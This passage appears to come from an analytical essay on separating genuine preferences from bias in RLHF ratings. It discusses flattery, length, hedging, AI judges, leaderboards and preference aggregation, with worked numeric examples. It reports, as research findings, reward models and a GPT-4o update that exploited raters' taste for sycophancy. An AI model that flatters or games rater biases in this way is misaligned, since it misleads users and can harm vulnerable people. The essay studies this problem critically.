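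The study did not use real people because testing an inferred reward requires knowing the participant's true reward, which the researchers would have had to infer from what the participant did or said. If they were wrong about which biases affected that evidence, they would also be wrong about the participant's true preferences, and nothing in the experiment would reveal the mistake.

### Looking for inconsistencies

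Developers could collect other kinds of evidence. According to Dandekar and colleagues, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin hold that mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them. For example, a rater might keep picking the answer on the left even after the two answers swap places. This looks like clear evidence of error if we assume only that an answer's position doesn't affect its value. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but it is still a claim about what matters to the rater.

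Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of such tests in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across wordings of a question, and that many ratings don't. In one public dataset, one person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, one person gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

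These checks can identify ratings with little or no preference behind them, but a steady bias passes them. A rater who favours long answers will still favour them next month, whatever the wording. A rater who thinks about the question and changes their mind will fail, even if their new view is more considered. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that consistency checks cannot detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean something other than what the researchers intended.

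Their analysis also relies on judgements about what people could reasonably care about. They examined 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They concluded that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases, because the content, such as a routine greeting, gave no plausible basis for one. That is probably right for greetings, but the scores alone could not establish it.

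Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change the standard that a system learns. In the data on harmful requests, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The stricter verdicts may be more genuine, but part of the difference could be an artefact, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

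### Slower, better-informed and later judgements

The most appealing reply is that raters can correct themselves. Developers could give them more time or more information, or ask later whether they regret their choices. Suppose a rater adds 0.5 per page when judging quickly, but only 0.1 after spending ten minutes on each pair. Developers would like to conclude that a page is really worth 0.1 and that quick judgements overrate it by 0.4. What they have actually measured is

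v + b_quick = 0.5

v + b_slow = 0.1

These equations show that the two biases differ by 0.4, but they do not determine v, which is 0.1 if slow judgements are unbiased and 0.5 if quick judgements are. In the second case, slow judgements underrate each page by 0.4, which could happen if studying every word for ten minutes makes long answers more tedious than they would be for someone who skims them for what they need. Testing the rater under a further condition adds an equation but also another unknown bias. To find v, developers must decide that the bias is zero, or some other known amount, under at least one condition.

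This decision is normative, because it gives one of the rater's judgements authority over another. There may be good reasons for it, since people who judge quickly often rely on shortcuts, and more time lets them check the content. But raters who have to deliberate may give too much weight to considerations that are easy to put into words. Data on how judgements change with time can't show which of these effects is the error.

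There is a stronger case for trusting a judgement made with better information. Suppose a rater prefers a long answer, learns that its second page is fabricated, and switches to the short one. Almost everyone, including the rater, would trust the second judgement. This assumes that the rater wants to judge by true beliefs, which is about as safe as a normative assumption can be. It becomes less safe when developers choose which of many true facts to mention. Either of two facts could leave raters better informed, but telling them how long each answer takes to read would probably make them favour short answers, while telling them what the short answer leaves out would probably make them favour long ones.

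Inferring a bias from regret assumes that the rater's later self is the better judge, even though using raters' own regrets may seem to avoid imposing anyone else's standards. In the earlier example of the smoker who wishes to quit, we naturally side with the wish. But someone can also regret an evening off because of guilt they would rather not feel, and then the regret may be the error.

People's views of their own rationality also depend on what has happened to them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. A developer who asked these people about their biases before the argument would have inferred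 different values than one who asked afterwards.

### Intervening on raters, or looking inside them

Experiments that change what people experience can reveal some biases that observation cannot. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. If two options succeed 80% and 60% of the time but a user fails to notice half of all successes, that user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40% and 30% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell such users apart, and in simulations every classifier performed at chance.

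An observer can better detect confirmation bias, which here means treating a trusted option's failures as successes, by making that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a user with this bias keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types almost completely. But forced failures don't expose the user who misses half of all successes, because that user sees failures correctly.

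Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. Their guarantees also hold only if users match one of the assumed models. The test works because whether each option failed is a matter of fact, so anyone who sees a success is mistaken. Developers have no comparable fact about what a page is worth to a rater.

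Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob acts as though his is even stronger, and she calls his bet instead of folding. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win.

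If Alice were a computer program whose variables meant what their names suggest, we could read her code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. With a real person, we would have to work out what patterns in the brain represent, and then decide which of those patterns are desires and which are errors.

### What developers can claim about a correct inversion

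When a rater model predicts every rating correctly, developers have confirmed only the sum v + b, not how much of it is preference and how much is bias. Their claim to have corrected for the bias therefore depends on an assumption about what raters value. For example, if extra length is worth nothing to raters, subtracting 0.5 per page removes the undeserved reward for it.

Whether long answers exploit the rater also depends on v. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about advertising. In their framework, an advert manipulates people if it leads them to act badly as judged by their own reward function. The same advert and purchases could therefore count as manipulation under one reward function and as helpful information under another.

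How much this matters depends on how controversial the condition is. Few people would defend a preference for the answer on the left or for a fabricated fact, so developers can correct these tendencies with some confidence. The value of length is more debatable, but developers could at least report how their results depend on the value they assume. Suppose an extra page is worth somewhere between 0 and 0.3, and length starts with a variance of 1 and is independent of quality. Training with τ = 0.1 will then leave average length unchanged if the value is 0 and raise it by three pages if the value is 0.3. People may not even agree on whether warmth or reassurance has positive value. Developers can't learn from more ratings whether they have removed a way to exploit raters or overruled what raters want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their own method risks paternalism when a language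 model overrides what raters explicitly chose.

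## Who decides which rater tendencies are treated as biases

Ratings show only the total weight a rater gives to a feature such as length or flattery, so someone has to decide how much of that weight a trained system should adopt. In practice AI developers decide, but they could defer to raters who have had time to reflect, to users, to the public or to another AI system.

### What a wrong classification costs

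The flattery example has mostly assumed that raters get nothing from flattery. Suppose instead that raters, who judge by q + 0.5f, really value a kind word at 0.2 per unit, and only the other 0.3 is bias. With the same starting policy as in the earlier calculations, average flattery after training is the remaining slope divided by τ. With τ = 1:

| What developers subtract | Remaining slope | Average flattery after training | Loss compared with the best policy |
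|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they treat all of it as preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 0.3, the actual bias | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5, because they treat all of it as bias | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |

The loss, which counts flattery at its real value and includes the KL penalty, is (remaining slope − 0.2)² / 2τ. Subtracting the whole 0.5 loses less than subtracting nothing because more than half of it is bias. If 0.4 of it were preference, subtracting everything would lose 0.08 and subtracting nothing only 0.005. Developers who think the real value is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 minimize their expected loss by leaving a slope of 0.2, but they need a source other than the ratings for those odds.

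Developers who mistake a preference for a bias train the system to override people. If they instead mistake a bias for a preference, the system keeps exploiting it and they describe this as serving people. New ratings from the same people would only encourage this second mistake.

### Developers and their lists

Developers already decide which rater tendencies count as biases when they write guidelines for raters and list the features they consider spurious. There is a good case for this, since developers can look for patterns across far more conversations than any rater sees, and outsiders can hold them responsible for a written policy. In Shah and colleagues' account, designers start with a policy for how the system should behave, such as treating all users with equal courtesy without "sucking up" to them, and technical alignment makes the system follow it. On this view, a rater's taste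 for flattery is an error if it departs from the policy, even if the rater would defend it.

Some features hardly need a policy, because raters don't like them either. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, such as padding or technical jargon. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models:

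| Feature added | People preferred the altered answer | Reward models preferred it | Reward models after a joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 45.2% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | about 23% |

People could also declare a tie, while the reward models always scored one answer higher, so ties may explain part of the gap. The gap is still large, and the reward models also favoured vague answers far more than people did. In these cases, most of the excess is the reward models' own error, which developers can remove without overriding anyone's preferences.

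Reward models preferred answers with structured formatting, such as numbered lists, 89.5% of the time, and on average people preferred them too. Bharadwaj and colleagues nevertheless trained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the added feature always lost. This brought the models closer to people's preferences on jargon, vagueness and, slightly, length. But the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure, and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy, which the models had favoured slightly less than people did. Scores on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench2, barely changed, so developers who relied on that test would not have noticed these shifts.

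A list can also reflect its writers' tastes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) divides 19 features of chatbot answers into two "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features that a reward model learns by accident. It classes eloquence and positive sentiment as spoilers, but also lists both among the desirable traits the reward model learned. Both descriptions can be reasonable depending on the prompt, which a single list for all prompts can't reflect. Eloquence is part of a good wedding speech, but it may only disguise a bad medical answer.

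### Length and formatting on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to compare answers from two unnamed models. In 2024, its operators were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their response, which was to control for length and for three kinds of formatting: headers, bold text and lists. They added these features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

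P(model A beats model B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ · (style of A's answer − style of B's answer) )

Here s is a model's strength apart from style, and γ measures how much each style feature affects users' choices. Fitting both together ranks the models as if their answers had the same style. GPT-4o-mini fell in this ranking and several Claude models rose.

The coefficient γ is the sum v + b from the previous section, so it includes any real value users get from a well-organised answer. LMSYS didn't claim otherwise. It said in its post that both style and content affect human preference, and it offered the adjustment as a way to see the two effects separately. This is a sensible compromise for a leaderboard, since readers can look at both rankings. But developers training a system have to choose one reward, and if they subtract all of γ, they treat all of v as an error.

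The list of controls has also varied. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time. Users presumably value fast answers, so loading time is a confounder only if the aim is to compare the text. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has extended its controls to emoji and positive sentiment. It warns that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better. If so, the adjustment would penalise models for quality that accompanies a positive tone.

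Fein and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by holding correctness fixed. They describe their target for length in two ways. The first is that verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, which almost anyone could accept. The second, which is much stronger, is that length should make no difference in reward between equally correct answers. The first would still let a reward model favor short solutions because readers prefer them, but the second would not.

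### How unsure an answer should sound

Fein and colleagues are equally explicit about uncertainty. For a reward model that is capable of the task, they propose this ranking, which they call normative:

direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

A hedge is a useful warning when an answer is wrong and a distraction when it is right. By this standard, raters who prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct are making a mistake, and reward models trained on their choices reproduce it.

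The ranking seems right, but it doesn't specify the size of the gaps between outcomes, which determines when a system should hedge. Suppose hedging lowers the reward by 0.2 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.5 when the answer is wrong. A system with probability p of being right then does better to hedge when 0.2p < 0.5(1 − p), or when p is below 71%. If hedging instead lowers the reward by 0.5 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.1 when it is wrong, the system should hedge only when p is below 17%. Both sets of numbers satisfy the ranking. A patient asking about drug interactions might want the first system, and someone asking for help with a pub quiz might want the second.

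Under the standard, an answer's score also depends on whether it turns out to be right, so a correct guess stated directly scores higher than an honest admission of guessing. A policy trained on many questions would still learn to hedge on those it often gets wrong, provided it can tell them apart from the rest. A developer who values honesty for its own sake might object to even one guess presented as knowledge, including one that turned out to be right. People can therefore agree on every fact about an answer and still disagree about which raters are biased.

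### Raters on reflection

Shah and colleagues say biases sometimes lead people to make decisions they would not endorse "upon deeper reflection". This makes raters the judges of their own errors, which is probably the least paternalistic way for developers to correct them. Their aim for oversight goes further, to feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect.

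Economists face the same problem when a government wants to know which policy would leave people better off and those people choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) propose relying on choices alone as far as possible. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice, such as the order of the options or the time available. They treat option A as better than option B only if, under every condition that counts, the person never picks B when A is available.

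The rater in this example adds 0.5 per page in quick judgements and 0.1 in slow ones. Without random errors, an answer that is one page longer but 0.6 lower in quality loses under both conditions, so the short answer is better. If the long answer is only 0.05 lower, it wins both times. If it is 0.3 lower, the rater picks it when hurried and picks the short one otherwise, so the method leaves the two unranked. Developers would learn that a page is worth between 0.1 and 0.5. That range reflects the rater's judgements better than a single number would, but it is still too vague to set a reward.

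Bernheim and Rangel allow evaluators to narrow the range by discarding choices if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in front of a car is not evidence that they wanted to be hit. Developers could likewise discard a rating if the rater had misread the answer or missed a fabricated source. But a rater who enjoys a compliment may understand what they are choosing, in which case the same test gives no reason to discard the rating.

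Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object to a more ambitious version of the project. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and then try to recover what the inner agent wants. In one example, a cafeteria customer tends to choose whichever food the staff display most prominently. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge and powers of reasoning, this customer might still want cake when they see cake first, because a desire that depends on context need not involve any mistake in reasoning. They also argue that psychology gives little reason to believe the inner agent exists.

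In the formula q + b·f, q represents the inner agent's judgement and b·f represents the shell. If Infante and colleagues are right, some raters may have no fixed q to recover. Developers could reply that they need only a reasonable standard, which seems fair. But for such raters, the developers would then be choosing a standard and adjusting the ratings to meet it, rather than discovering what the raters wanted.

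The objection is much weaker for factual mistakes, because people who reflect with better information usually reach the same answer. It matters most for tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* distinguishes lasting differences between raters from changes in the same rater under different working conditions. If a rater wants reassurance when distressed and bluntness when calm, somebody has to decide which preference to use. A calm rater is probably better at checking facts, but may be worse at judging what a distressed user needs.

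### Users and the warmth of GPT-4o

Users, unlike the raters who work for the developer, have to rely on the model's answers. They know what they asked for and can often tell whether an answer helped, so developers need a good reason to overrule them. But users' choices contain the same biases as raters' choices, and a company that earns money from satisfied users has little incentive to look for those biases.

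On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

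In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer model, and some described it as losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and soon made GPT-5 friendlier. In January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It also pointed to new settings that let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

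The protests show that a developer who treats all warmth as exploitation will remove something that many people say they value. They don't show that the April rollback was a mistake, because users missed a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn. The 0.1% figure is weak evidence that few people cared, since only paying users could still select the model and they had to look for it. Users' attachment to the model also doesn't settle whether it was good for them. Lawsuits filed in 2025 allege that GPT-4o's agreeableness contributed to delusions and suicides, and if that is true, users' choices gave little indication of the harm.

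Leaderboards give developers a similar incentive to please raters. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had "customized" a version of Llama 4 to "optimize for human preference", and they changed their policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). They objected to the lack of disclosure and the unfair comparison. They could hardly object to optimizing for human preference, because that is what the leaderboard measures.

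### An AI judge

Developers could also ask a language model which ratings are biased. Horter and colleagues do this for each rating separately. A judge model reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets β for that rating:

β = σ( k · (θ − D) )

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a rating must be before it loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

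Horter and colleagues open with the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken and studied philosophy, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An AI judge can apply such rules to thousands of ratings without fatigue. Horter and colleagues defend their method by saying that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational.

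To test it, they took questions designed to provoke known biases, each with a correct and a biased answer, and simulated raters who usually picked the biased one. They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, against the resulting reward model. Before this training, it answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger dataset correctly. Afterwards:

| Biased picks for every correct pick | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set by the judge |
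|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly. A second dataset gave similar results, 49.2% against about 10%, but its test set had only 21 questions.

The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. On some types, the judge consistently favoured the wrong answer, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to detect this and reverse its scores. They also chose k and θ by how well the reward model identified the known correct answers. The people who wrote the answer key therefore still decided what counted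 as a bias, and the judge applied their decision.

These are strong results for biases with a known right answer, but the method still does not invert a bias, because its formula describes how much to trust each rating rather than how the rater produced it. In a model of a rater, the probabilities of the two possible picks must add up to 100%. Horter and colleagues use a different β depending on which answer the rater chose. If the correct answer leads by 1, a β of 0.9 gives a 71% chance of picking it, while a β of 0.2 gives a 45% chance of picking the wrong one. These add up to 116%, so no rater could behave this way.

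The judge's estimates of β affect the inferred reward. In the original flattery example, the plain answer is actually 0.5 better, but raters pick the flattering one 62% of the time. If the judge gives those flattering picks a β of 0.2 and the other 38% a β of 0.9, the fitted reward puts the plain answer ahead by about 1.5. If the flattering picks get a β of 0.5 instead, the lead falls to 0.14. The lead therefore depends on how strongly the judge suspects the flattering picks, not on how much raters overvalue flattery. With three biased picks for every correct one, the correct answer comes out ahead only if the correct picks get more than three times the β of the biased ones. If every rater picked the biased answer, down-weighting could not put the correct one ahead.

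AI judges also have their own preferences. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three commercial language models to choose between answers, the models preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. This evidence is indirect, because neither study asked its judges to detect bias, whereas Horter and colleagues did. Still, a model that prefers sycophantic answers more often than people do is a poor choice for deciding whether a rater favors them too much.

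Agreement between AI systems can't replace a standard either. Revel and colleagues found that a reward model still disagreed with human choices on 26% of the pairs in its training data. A separate language model agreed with the people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had consistently agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had consistently disagreed. The people may have chosen carelessly on the disputed pairs, or the two AI systems may both judge helpfulness by criteria that the people rejected. Telling which requires an independent decision about those pairs.

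### The public, and raters who disagree

The strongest reason to involve the public is that a chatbot's behavior affects people who never use it, such as the other party in a quarrel when the chatbot always takes its user's side. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the result. Principles chosen this way have more legitimacy than a list written inside a company. But a principle such as "do not flatter" is too general to settle whether developers should leave a slope of 0.2 or 0, and a majority may vote to remove something that only a minority needs.

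Ordinary RLHF already combines raters' preferences through a kind of vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects ratings but that the reward model can't see, including who the rater is. They prove that if raters compare every pair of outputs equally often, a standard reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each output by its average chance of beating the others. This happens because fitting the model adjusts each output's score until its predicted average win rate matches the actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large.

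Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose seeing this information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 0.92, but the version without it wins 80% of comparisons, so training removes it. Nobody in this example is biased, but a developer who saw that 20% of raters kept choosing the less popular answer might dismiss them as noisy.

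Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average value of outputs from such comparisons alone, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly they prefer it. The ranking is still correct if hidden context affects every output in the same random way. Flattery probably doesn't meet that condition, because raters who enjoy it differ from other raters mainly in how they judge flattering answers.

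The voting rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. A rater who mildly prefers warm answers and expects others to prefer cold ones can gain influence by choosing the warm answer every time. Developers who estimated b from these ratings would mistake this strategy for a bias or a strong preference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of values for each output instead of a single score, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the method learned from both kinds of rating together, the outputs explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% and 77% when it learned from each kind separately, a drop that revealed the mixture. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, one version of the method ranked a harmful answer above a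 safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model.

That is a useful safeguard when one group of raters is watching for danger, but as a general rule it gives the most critical raters something close to a veto. If a minority finds warmth irritating, a system trained this way will be cold to everyone. The method also can't distinguish variation caused by bias from variation caused by differing values, because the theory represents both as hidden context.

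In the flattery example, suppose half the raters really value flattery at 0.5 per unit, while the other half get nothing from it but are swayed just as much. Everyone judges answers by q + 0.5f, so the ratings don't reveal the disagreement. At τ = 1, developers who leave a weight of 0.25 on flattery, the average of the two groups' values, produce average flattery of 0.25, when the first group's values call for 0.5 and the second's for none. Letting each person set the level of warmth would serve the first group well, but the second group might choose the same setting because flattery would sway that choice too.
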